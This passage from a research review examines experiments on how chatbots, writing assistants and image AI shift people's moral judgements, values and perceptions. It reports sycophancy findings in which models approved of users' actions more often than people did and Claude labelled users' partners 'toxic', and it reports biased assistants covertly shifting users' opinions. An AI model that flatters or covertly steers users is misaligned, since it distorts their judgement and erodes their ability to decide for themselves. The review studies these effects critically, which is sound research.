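The chatbot always pushed high first ratings down and low ones up, which makes the later results hard to interpret because such ratings tend to move the same way without any persuasion. Suppose Marta usually rates an act 7 but gives it an 8 on a bad day. Her next rating will probably be lower even if nobody tries to change her mind. This is called regression to the mean. The steady average after the off-topic conversations does not rule it out, because high ratings that fall and low ratings that rise cancel each other out.

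Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the off-topic cases into those with first ratings above 5 and those with first ratings below 5. Right after the conversations, ratings had moved significantly more with the persuasive chatbot than in the matching off-topic cases (p = 0.045 for leniency and 0.008 for strictness). The immediate effect is therefore probably real, though the p-value for leniency is only just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

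Two weeks later, high ratings in the off-topic cases had also fallen significantly, and low ones had risen somewhat, while ratings in the persuasive cases had stayed roughly the same. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted. But the off-topic cases were catching up, so the chatbot's advantage was shrinking. The key test is whether ratings changed more between the first and last measurements in the persuasive cases than in the matching off-topic ones, and the researchers do not report that comparison.

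The reported "persuasion index" was still higher for the persuasive chatbot after two weeks, at 0.158 compared with 0.030. The index divides the change in a rating by the first rating. After a persuasive conversation, any change in the direction the chatbot wanted counts as positive. After an off-topic conversation, every rise counts as positive and every fall as negative. A rating that drifts from 8 to 7 therefore adds 0.125 to the index if the chatbot argued for a lower rating, but subtracts 0.125 if the conversation was off-topic, so drift alone could produce a difference in the index.

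Randomly assigning the chatbot to argue for leniency or strictness could solve the problem. High ratings would drift equally in both groups, so any remaining difference would be due to the chatbot. Another group could discuss the same acts with a neutral chatbot, since five minutes of thought might soften an extreme judgement without any persuasion.

### A thinking partner told to stay neutral

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can unintentionally affect people's values. In each of three rounds, the same 200 American adults read a real request for advice from Reddit, wrote their advice, and answered 19 questions from a longer version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire.

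In all three requests, a person's own plans conflicted with other people's needs or wishes. One writer had to choose between a better job in another city and staying where their partner was happy to live. Another wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. The third provided most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability and had just agreed to rent a home two hours away.

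In the second round, 150 participants discussed the request with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The models had instructions to help people think without recommending an action or promoting any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the request. Nobody used AI in the first or third round.

The main outcome was the weight people gave to personal values compared with social ones:

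personal focus = (4*OC* + 3*SE*) / 7 − (5*CO* + 5*ST*) / 10

*OC*, *SE*, *CO* and *ST* are a person's average ratings for openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence, each minus the person's average for the whole questionnaire. Each multiplier is the number of questions about that value. A score of zero means personal and social values have equal weight.

Compared with people who read the fixed text, those who used ChatGPT moved 0.43 points towards personal focus, those who used Claude moved 0.38 and those who used Gemini moved 0.31. These shifts, of 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, are similar to the effect of exercises designed to change people's value priorities, although the instructions to the models named no values. Most of the shift came from self-enhancement. Raw ratings for self-transcendence, which includes caring about others, barely changed.

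By the end of the third round, the differences from the comparison group were close to zero, though the chatbot users had not necessarily returned to their starting point. Their scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points between the second and third rounds, and a rise of 0.11 in the comparison group's scores closed the rest of the gap. Advising several people on dilemmas of this kind may itself move the adviser slightly towards personal focus.

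Rahman and colleagues interpret the result as a brief change in which values were active while people made a judgement, not a change in people's lasting ranking of values. It is unclear which part of the conversation caused the change. Conversations took about four minutes longer than reading, so extra time to think may have contributed. The models could also introduce new points, unlike the fixed text. The researchers compared the wording of the conversations with the advice people wrote, but did not measure how much attention each conversation gave to personal and social considerations. People's ratings of the model did not predict how far they shifted.

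### Whether a Western slant explains the direction

Rahman and colleagues suggest that the values the models express pushed people towards personal focus. They cite many audits in which commercial language models lean towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, where people tend to give more weight to autonomy and achievement. The slant remains when researchers reword or translate their questions or ask the model to play a different character, though the details of the model's answers vary and partly mirror the user's own values. In an experiment by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, AI suggestions also drew the style of people's writing towards Western conventions.

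A slant in what models write may not carry over to their users, and this experiment can't show whether it did, because all the participants were American and so were the three companies whose models they used. A simpler explanation for the shift towards personal focus is that a helpful assistant may dwell on the interests of the person asking, and each request came from someone whose plans conflicted with family or a partner. Researchers could test this by having the stepfather ask for advice instead of the would-be trainer. The conversation should still move people towards personal focus if the slant is responsible, but the shift should shrink or reverse if the models favour whoever is asking.

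Participants moved in the same direction but did not agree more. Their value rankings varied about as much as the comparison group's, and their advice was no more alike. A study that measured only whether participants became more similar would have missed the shift.

### Why one effect seemed to last and the other faded

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect how long a shift lasts.

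| | Teng and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 53 young adults in Hong Kong | 200 adults in the United States |
| Chatbot's instructions | Shift the rating in a set direction | Help people think, without recommending anything |
| Comparison | Conversation on an unrelated topic | AI-written text about the same dilemma |
| Outcome | Judgements of particular acts | Value priorities |
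| Later measurement | The same acts, after 14 to 16 days | New questions after a new dilemma, minutes later |
| Later result | Still shifted, but perhaps no more than ratings would have drifted anyway | No detectable difference from the comparison group |

The chatbot's intent to persuade might explain the contrast. An argument can give a person a reason that they remember later, such as the manager being under pressure from his family. A conversation that only brings career prospects to mind may stop having an effect once the person thinks about something else. But this is only a guess, because neither experiment varied the chatbot's intent while keeping everything else the same.

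The studies also measured different outcomes, which is at least as good an explanation. Teng and colleagues asked about the same acts again, so participants could remember their earlier answers or the arguments behind them. Rahman and colleagues asked different questions after an unrelated dilemma. If they had returned to the original dilemma two weeks later, they might have found that people still gave the advice they had reached with the chatbot. Teng and colleagues might have found no effect on judgements of new acts, since the shift they observed did not reliably extend even to how much punishment the same acts deserved.

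The samples explain less of the contrast because, although young adults' values are somewhat less settled than older people's, neither experiment shows that younger participants shifted for longer. There may also be no contrast to explain, given the regression problem. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign people to a persuasive or a neutral conversation about the same dilemma, then measure both their judgement of it and their value priorities, immediately and two weeks later.

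### Words that people adopt as their own

A writing assistant can influence people as they put an opinion into words. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which the information scientist Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People given an assistant biased for or against social media were twice as likely as those without AI help to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

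*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, extended this work with two experiments involving 2,582 people in total. The assistant suggested ways to complete participants' sentences that favoured one side of an issue. The issues included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be able to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey after the writing task, participants' attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position.

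Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that participants did not realise their opinions had shifted, and that warning them about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect. This surprised Williams-Ceci, because warnings protect people against misinformation. One possible reason is that a reader can identify and reject a false claim, but a suggested phrase need not be false, and the writer may already have built a paragraph around it.

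Long before chatbots, psychologists found that people who tailor a message to an audience later judge its subject in line with what they wrote. People also infer their attitudes partly from their own behaviour. Either tendency could lead people who use an AI's suggested wording to sincerely adopt the opinion it expresses. Rahman and colleagues cite this research and also note that, in the Williams-Ceci experiments, an interactive assistant changed attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as fixed text. Reading the arguments therefore does not seem to explain the whole effect.

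Rahman and colleagues' own experiment offers only partial support. They measured what share of the main words in each participant's advice also appeared in the model's side of that person's conversation. This share was 5 to 7 percentage points higher than when they compared the advice with another participant's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. People seldom copied whole phrases, and the longest run of main words they shared with the model averaged fewer than two words. They seem to have picked up vocabulary and ideas, but those who picked up more did not shift their value priorities further, so the borrowed words may not have caused the shift.

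The researchers made these writing assistants biased on purpose, and ordinary assistants may be less biased, or biased in different directions on different issues. But many people use the same few models, so even a slight bias could push much of a population the same way.

### Approval and the willingness to apologise

Researchers call an AI model sycophantic when it flatters users or agrees with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models approved of users' past or planned actions 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models approved of the writer's behaviour in 51 percent of cases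 on average.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an approving or a critical chatbot, which replied eight times.

People who discussed a conflict of their own with the approving chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people who used the critical one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. Both differences were larger in the imagined conflicts, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to take these steps. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent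 of those who had used the critical chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had used the approving one.

A warm, humanlike tone had no more effect on these judgements than a neutral one. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its approval influenced them just as much. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and this omission may explain part of their effect.

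These experiments compared approval only with criticism, because Cheng and colleagues had found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore don't show how much of the difference came from approval making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them sorry. The researchers also couldn't know who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments measured participants' judgement and intentions about one conflict, straight after the conversation. Someone who decides not to apologise to her sister may value kindness and loyalty as much as before.

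People rated the approving replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more willing to use the same source again. Cheng and colleagues warn that companies which train models to satisfy users will therefore tend to make them more sycophantic. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop and calls for independent, long-term studies that measure effects on users' judgement.

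### What people ask Claude to decide

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar patterns in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models classify and summarise the conversations. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They distinguish three kinds of distortion. In reality distortion, a person comes to hold false beliefs. Claude might agree with Marta that someone from the shelter must have burgled the flat below hers, though she has no evidence. In value judgement distortion, a person makes a judgement that does not reflect their own values. Marta might ask Claude whether a decent person would sign the petition and accept its verdict. In action distortion, a person acts against their values. Marta might send the council a letter written by Claude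 that leaves out what she cares about most.

The researchers mostly measured whether a conversation could plausibly lead to distortion. They also looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief. The table combines their figures with approximate rates from Anthropic's summary.

| Kind of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
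|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048 percent |
| Value judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018 percent |

About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, the highest share of any topic, compared with under 1 percent of those about software. In the conversations about values, users asked questions such as "am I wrong?", and Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" or told users they deserved better. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them. This is therefore closer to delegation than to the covert persuasion in the Hong Kong experiment.

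To study change over time, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics cannot fully explain the increase. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual. People may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Alternatively, fewer people may have sent ratings to complain about simple mistakes as Claude made fewer of them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

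Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had actually made distorted value judgements or taken distorted actions, probably because those signs included regret. Ratings stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

High ratings do not necessarily make later models worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which companies use in training to predict which reply people would prefer. They gave 360 artificial prompts designed to invite distorting replies to Claude, and used the preference model to choose among up to 32 replies to each. This selection did not make distorting replies much more or less common. The result is some evidence against a strong feedback loop, but it also means that the preference model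 did little to discourage them.

### Why potential for distortion is not proof of changed values

A transcript rarely shows what a person values. If Marta asks whether signing the petition would be wrong and Claude says yes, Claude may have replaced her judgement or confirmed it. Even if she always follows Claude's advice, she may have good reason to. Sharma and colleagues use doctors to make the same point. Patients depend on doctors for both information and treatment, so doctors could override what patients want, but many serve their patients' wishes well.

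The researchers also saw each conversation separately, so they did not know what a user valued before it or whether she thought differently a month later. To show that values had changed, they would have needed to measure users' values before and after the conversations, and compare the users with similar people who had not had such conversations. The classification is rough as well. The AI's ratings were within one level of human ratings in over 95 percent of cases, but the scale had only four levels, from none to severe.

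These limits could also hide real changes. A person who regrets a decision may never tell Claude, and someone whose values have slowly changed may see nothing to regret. The researchers detected no actual distorted value judgements in the December sample, but they did find signs of them among the rated conversations. The true rate of actual distortion could be lower than the rate of potential distortion or higher than the rate of visible regret.

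### How quickly judgements shift and whether they return

The experiments found shifts in judgements, attitudes or value priorities immediately after a few minutes of talking or writing, so half of the initial change must happen within minutes. The shift towards personal focus also faded quickly, with more than half of the difference from the comparison group gone by the end of that experiment's third round, which took about six minutes.

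Other effects of persuasion last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite experiments in which AI-written political messages had durable effects, and another in which people's confidence stayed in line with an AI adviser's when they later made decisions alone. Teng and colleagues contrast their two-week result with earlier research in which people who had conformed to a group's opinion went back to their own within about three days. Because of the regression problem, their experiment does not establish that a chatbot's influence lasts longer than other people's.

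Changes in value priorities can also last. In an experiment by Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, a 30-minute exercise meant to make people care more about others still had a detectable effect four weeks later. Unlike the neutral conversations, this exercise targeted a particular value. Perhaps a shift lasts when people work out reasons for it and fades when a conversation only brings certain considerations to mind, but nobody has tested this directly with chatbots.

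Stopping the influence may not be enough to undo it. In the writing experiments, telling people afterwards that the assistant was biased did not return their attitudes to where they had been, at least within the same session. This may be a small case of hysteresis, but the shift could have faded on its own by the next day. The experiments on approval measured nothing after the first session, so we can't tell from them whether people became more willing to apologise once they had stopped talking to the chatbot.

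No experiment has followed people for months or years as they consult an assistant about moral questions. The effects might add up, or people might get used to the assistant and respond less. Even a temporary effect could matter to someone who asks for advice before every important decision, because it would recur each time. Her priorities might be back to normal an hour later, after she had already sent the message or turned down the job. Some Claude users regretted messages to partners and relatives as soon as they had sent them.

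## How AI changes what people notice and how they interpret it

People weigh only what they notice, and they judge it by what they think it is. When Marta sees a man sitting on the wall outside the homeless shelter, he may look to her like someone waiting for a bed or someone watching the houses. Her sympathy for him depends on which she sees, even if her values stay the same. Software can influence what people notice and how they interpret it by telling them what is in front of them, even without smart glasses or implants.

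Suppose Marta gives helping others a weight of 3 and safety a weight of 2, and each consideration counts in proportion to the attention she pays it:

support for the shelter = 3 × (attention to people in need) − 2 × (attention to danger)

If she pays both equal attention, say 1 each, the result is 3 − 2 = 1, and she refuses to sign the petition. If alerts from her doorbell camera double her attention to danger, the result is 3 − 4 = −1, and she signs. But she would also sign if her attention stayed equal and safety came to matter twice as much to her. Researchers who record only her decision can't tell which change occurred.

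*Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) describes how chatbots might shift users' attention over many conversations. People tend to ask questions that fit what they already believe, and the chatbot adapts to them. Some possibilities then come up repeatedly while others stop appearing, and the user grows more confident without learning anything new. The paper is theoretical and reports no data of its own. Experiments on how AI affects perception mostly use much simpler tasks.

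### How an AI enlarged a small human bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and said whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. Most of this small bias came from the early trials.

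The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers. When it classified new groups of faces, it answered "more sad" 65 percent of the time. After they trained the same program on the correct answers instead, it was 96 percent accurate and almost unbiased, so its design did not cause the bias.

The program enlarged the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. Suppose the answers had nothing to do with the faces, but 53 percent of them happened to be "sad". A program that always predicted "sad" would be right 53 percent of the time, while one that predicted "sad" at random 53 percent of the time would be right only 50.2 percent (0.53² + 0.47²). Exaggerating the bias therefore makes the predictions more accurate. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the program on random answers with a 3-point bias. It then called every group sad. When they added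 the same bias to otherwise correct answers, the program did not enlarge it.

In the last stage, 50 new people judged 150 groups of faces without the AI and showed no overall bias. They then judged 300 more. Each time, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, they changed their answer 33 percent of the time. More importantly, their first answers, given before they saw the AI's answer for that group, also became more biased. The share of "more sad" answers rose from 51 percent in the first block of trials to 61 percent in the last.

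The researchers repeated the experiment with people in place of the AI. People who had studied the original answers called 55 percent of new groups sad, not significantly more than the original 53 percent. Seeing these people's answers did not make the next participants more biased. In two further versions, the researchers misled participants about whether the answers came from an AI or a person.

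| Whose answers participants saw | Whose answers they thought they saw | "More sad" in the first block | "More sad" in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI's | An AI's | 50.7 percent | 61.4 percent |
| An AI's | Another person's | 50.5 percent | 55.3 percent |
| Other people's | An AI's | 49.0 percent | 54.6 percent |
| Other people's | Other people's | No significant trend (average 51.5 percent) | No significant trend (average 51.5 percent) |

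Both the answers and their label affected how much bias participants learned. The same AI answers had less influence when participants thought they came from a person, perhaps because people expected an AI to be better at the task. The human partners were also less biased than the AI, so participants had less bias to learn from them.

### Whether people saw differently or only answered differently

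An accurate AI improved people's judgement. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people watched moving dots and estimated what percentage moved to the right. They worked with three algorithms in varying order. One was always correct, one gave estimates about 25 points too high, and one made random errors. With the biased algorithm, people's own estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 when they worked alone. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. Both effects were larger in other participants, who used only one algorithm and for longer.

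Participants gave each estimate before they saw the algorithm's, so they were not copying it. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had equally large effects. People may be less likely to correct an influence they underestimate.

These results don't prove that the faces looked sadder or that more dots seemed to move right. Someone who saw the faces exactly as before might have learned to guess "sad" when unsure, because that was the AI's usual answer. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) raises the same problem about a study of diagnostic training, where accuracy could change because people tell cases apart better or because they are readier to give one answer. To distinguish a change in perception from a change in guessing, researchers could show people two groups of faces side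 by side and ask which is sadder, since a habit of saying "sad" would not help them choose.

The difference matters for values. If Marta really sees more menace in strangers' faces, she may feel afraid in the street, but if she has only learned to tick "suspicious" on a form, the habit may not affect her elsewhere.

### Stereotypes that AI strengthened or reversed

Glickman and Sharot also tested whether AI-made pictures affect people's judgments. They asked Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, for photographs of financial managers, and 85 percent of the results showed white men. Participants looked at six faces of different races and genders and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32 percent of the time before seeing the AI's pictures and 38 percent of the time afterwards. The share hardly changed in a comparison group that saw abstract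 patterns instead.

Pictures may spread such associations especially well because they usually show a person's gender, while a sentence about "the doctor" can leave it out. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) asked 423 Americans to look up occupations on Google. Those who searched for images afterwards associated the occupations more strongly with one gender than those who searched for text did. The difference was small on average (0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1) but large for some occupations. Participants saw ordinary search results, mostly from before image generators became common.

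AI advice can also work against a stereotype. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 782 people chose character traits that fitted their first impressions of strangers in photographs. Without help, people chose more traits associated with men, such as those suggesting competence, for male faces, and more traits associated with women, such as those suggesting warmth, for female faces. They then repeated the task with new faces and recommendations that they believed came from an AI analysing the photographs.

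When the recommendations followed the stereotypes, people's choices became more stereotyped. When the recommendations contradicted the stereotypes, the pattern reversed, and men received more of the traits associated with women and vice versa. In the last two experiments, the language model GPT-3.5 turned the recommended traits into short character descriptions. People were more likely to accept recommendations that contradicted the stereotypes when they read these descriptions instead of bare lists of traits.

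Allan and colleagues conclude from the first two experiments that advice spreads more easily when it reinforces a stereotype. But they compared people's final bias with the bias in the advice, without accounting for the stereotyped pattern people started with. If people begin with a bias of 0.2 and either kind of advice moves them by 0.3, stereotyped advice leaves them at 0.5 and the opposite advice leaves them at only 0.1 in the opposite direction, though both were equally influential. There is better evidence that people resisted unstereotyped advice about men, which they were more reluctant to accept than stereotyped advice. They accepted both kinds of advice about women equally readily.

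The advice stayed on the screen while people chose, so some may simply have clicked what it recommended. Writing an essay takes more thought. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), people read about a person and then wrote an essay about that person's career. Seventy-one percent of the essays written with a gender-biased language model recommended a stereotyped occupation, compared with 45 percent of those written without AI and 39 percent of those written with a neutral model. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant, so the neutral model did not clearly reduce stereotyping.

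### Errors that continued after the AI was gone

A better test is to take the AI away. In Vicente and Matute (2023), *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants looked at pictures of made-up tissue samples and decided whether each patient had a fictional disease. They only had to see whether the sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. Half the participants got advice from an AI, which was right about most samples but always wrong about those with 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light.

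In the second of three experiments, people with the AI misclassified 35 percent of these samples, compared with 6 percent for people without it. After the researchers switched the AI off, people who had used it still misclassified 18 percent, while the others misclassified 5 percent. The former AI users also tended to make the same error on samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never judged. In the third experiment, the error rate fell only from 37 percent with the AI to 33 percent without it. Most participants in both experiments had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

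Warnings helped somewhat. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, told some students that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong. While the AI was on, these students misclassified 13 percent of the misleading samples, compared with 29 percent for students who had heard nothing about its accuracy. After the AI was switched off, the figures were 7 and 19 percent, but this difference was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, a general warning did reduce the bias people picked up from the AI. In a third, people who had read the warning still made more errors with the AI than people who had never used it. Warnings did not help in the experiments on biased writing assistants, perhaps because a slanted phrase, unlike the wrong recommendations here, can be true.

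People may also stop noticing things because an AI does it for them. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite observational evidence that doctors who had routinely used AI during colonoscopies (bowel examinations) found fewer growths when they worked without it. They caution that performing worse after losing a useful tool does not by itself show that the tool harmed the person. The right comparison is with how the same doctors would have performed if they had never used the AI.

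### What ultrasound shows, and what it asks of parents

Instruments older than AI have changed how people see whole categories of beings. In 2008 the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek analysed how ultrasound changes the way people see a foetus. The scan shows the foetus by itself, with the mother's body only as its surroundings. It also enlarges the foetus, so one a few centimetres long can look as big as a newborn on the screen. Parents who see this may begin to think of the foetus as a separate person and bond with it.

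The scan also makes the foetus a possible patient. Doctors measure the fold at the back of its neck, for example, to estimate the chance of Down's syndrome. The parents must then decide whether to have further tests, some of which carry a risk of miscarriage, and perhaps whether to continue the pregnancy. Even refusing the scan becomes a decision they may feel responsible for. Verbeek concluded that ultrasound can push people in opposite directions, because the picture may strengthen the bond with the foetus while the measurements make abortion an option.

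An ultrasound image alone seems to have little effect on people who have already made up their minds. Mary Gatter and colleagues examined the records of 15,575 visits to an abortion provider in Los Angeles in 2011. Of the women who chose to look at their scan, 98.4 percent had the abortion, compared with 99.0 percent of those who did not look. Looking was associated with continuing the pregnancy only among women who were less sure of their decision, who made up 7 percent of the total. The women chose whether to look, so some who did may already have had doubts. The study also measured only one decision, late in a process, so it can't show how decades of ultrasound images have affected the public's view of the foetus.

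Software now makes some of the choices that Verbeek attributed to the machine and its makers. If a program labels a measurement "abnormal" or chooses the most babylike frame for the parents to take home, it influences which of the two effects is stronger.

### Whale song and the decoding of animal calls

Sound can have a similar effect. In 1970 the biologist Roger Payne released *Songs of the Humpback Whale*, an album of underwater recordings made near Bermuda. The following year, he and Scott McVay reported that humpbacks repeat patterns of sound lasting up to half an hour, which the two men called songs. Many listeners had known whales mainly as a source of oil and meat. The record sold widely, and campaigners against whaling used the songs. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling.

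It is hard to tell how much the record contributed. The commission had already banned commercial humpback hunting by 1966 because so few were left, and several countries had given up whaling because it was no longer profitable. The songs may have mattered most for how people justified protection. An argument based on whales' singing, unlike one based on dwindling stocks, would still apply once the whales recovered.

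AI may let people hear more of what animals communicate. In 2024 Michael Pardo and colleagues used machine learning to study 469 calls by wild African elephants in Kenya. From the sound alone, their model correctly identified the intended recipient of 27.5 percent of the calls, compared with about 8 percent by chance. When the researchers played recordings to 17 elephants, the animals reacted more strongly to calls originally addressed to them. These results suggest that elephants use something like names.

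Also in 2024, researchers with Project CETI, which studies sperm whales, analysed almost 9,000 of the whales' short sequences of clicks. They found that whales combine a limited set of rhythms and tempos in many ways, but did not find out what the combinations mean. In 2025 Google announced DolphinGemma, a model trained on dolphin sounds that predicts the likely next sound, much as a language model predicts words. A model can make such predictions without information about what the sounds mean to dolphins, and none of these results is a translation.

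The three projects studied animals' sounds and responses, but did not measure whether the findings made people care more about animals. Researchers could test this by playing participants the same elephant calls, telling a randomly chosen half that the calls contain names, and asking them all some weeks later for their views on ivory, zoos and land for wildlife. The effect need not be favourable. Listeners might lose interest if most calls turned out to be about food, or they might feel close to an animal because a program had translated its calls into unusually human words.

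### Concepts that carry a technology's moral effect

Payne and McVay's use of the word "songs" may have mattered as well as the sounds, because it put whales among the creatures that make music. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink, 2025) argues that technology often affects morality through such concepts. The paper adds this idea, which it calls conceptual mediation, to Danaher and Sætra's list of mechanisms. Once one of those mechanisms is at work, a concept determines which rights, duties and permissions follow.

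Brain death is their main example. By the 1960s, mechanical ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had irreversibly stopped working. Halsband (2025), in *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance*, explains that such patients were dead by one standard and alive by another, which left doctors and relatives unsure how to treat them. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed a new definition of death based on the brain. Doctors could then switch off the ventilator, or remove organs for transplant while the heart was still beating, without regarding either act as killing the patient.

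Danaher and Sætra treated the ventilator as a technology that created new options. Hopster and colleagues accept this but think it leaves out how people came to see one of those options as permissible. Japan's history supports them. Japanese hospitals had ventilators too, but Japan did not legally allow organ donation after brain death until 1997. Public distrust after a controversial heart transplant in 1968 contributed to the delay, so the concept of brain death was not the only difference. Still, the ventilator alone was not enough to change the norm.

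Hopster and colleagues distinguish three versions of their claim. The weakest is that moral change often happens through concepts but need not. For example, people who own smartphones may come to expect quick replies without putting the expectation into words. The moderate version holds that a moral change always involves applying a moral concept differently, so the expectation becomes a moral change only when people think of replying as a duty. The strongest version holds that the concept itself must change, as "ownership" might if people applied it to objects in virtual worlds. Hopster and colleagues find the moderate version plausible but do not try to prove it. The moderate version is partly a matter of definition, because it excludes changes in behaviour that involve no moral concept. The weakest version is enough to make concepts worth studying.

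Concepts can also slow changes in values. If people reserve "moral rights" for humans, they can live with increasingly capable robots without granting them any. Likewise, people who insist that only humans have names might hear Pardo and colleagues' evidence of "name-like" calls among elephants and see no reason to treat elephants differently.

### Whether a changed judgement leads to changed values

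The experiments on faces, dots, occupations and tissue samples measured judgements of fact or first impressions, not values. Someone who comes to think that most financial managers are white men might value equality as much as before, and might even support stronger measures against discrimination. But such judgements and impressions can do harm without any change in values, for example if they lead an employer to overlook a good candidate.

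The historical cases are closer to values but also ambiguous. People who began to care about whales may have extended an existing concern for animals to one more species. In Marta's sum, the weight on caring for animals would stay the same, and whales would be counted for the first time. Such a change can transform laws and behaviour without altering how anybody ranks basic values.

Altered perception could still change a person's values if it lasted long enough. If Marta's doorbell camera made her see danger every day for years, she might organise her life around safety, choose friends who did the same, and come to rank security higher even away from home. This is plausible, but the panel studies of American adults suggest that most influences on attitudes fade, and nobody has followed people long enough to see whether altered perception is an exception.

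Researchers could test the step directly by randomly assigning people to use a biased or an accurate camera app for several months, then giving everyone written dilemmas that state all the relevant facts and have nothing to do with cameras. If only attention had changed, the two groups should judge these dilemmas alike. If people who had used the biased app still gave more weight to safety, and also rated security higher on Schwartz's portrait questionnaire, their values would probably have changed. Testing them again some months after they deleted the app would show whether the change lasted.

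### How fast perception changes and whether it changes back

People's judgements of what they see can shift within a single session. In the experiment on faces, the share of "more sad" answers had made half of its observed rise after roughly 150 to 200 groups of faces, assuming it rose steadily. The share might have kept rising with more trials, so the true halfway point could be later. Few researchers have checked how long such effects last.

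| What people judged | Last measurement |
|---|---|
| Faces and moving dots, with a biased AI | While still using the AI |
| Who looks like a financial manager | Straight after seeing the AI's pictures |
| Strangers' characters | With the AI's advice on the screen |
| Tissue samples | After the researchers switched the AI off, in the same session |
| Links between gender and fields of study, after image searches | Three days later |

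After three days, people who had searched for images were still quicker than the comparison group to link men with science and women with the liberal arts. Guilbeault and colleagues consider this result only suggestive, because psychologists disagree about how reliable such reaction-time tests are. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss an experiment with a longer follow-up, in which conversations with an AI corrected people's misconceptions about psychology. Two months later, those people still did better than others who had talked to an AI about a neutral topic. That experiment concerned factual beliefs, which people can keep by remembering an explanation, so a biased impression of faces may not last in the same way.

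There is weak evidence that accurate information can quickly undo a biased impression. In the experiment on dots, many participants used the biased algorithm before the accurate one, but people's estimates with the accurate algorithm were on average no more biased than when they had worked alone. The tissue experiments, however, show that simply removing a biased AI may not undo its effect, at least for the rest of the session, which is a small-scale form of hysteresis.

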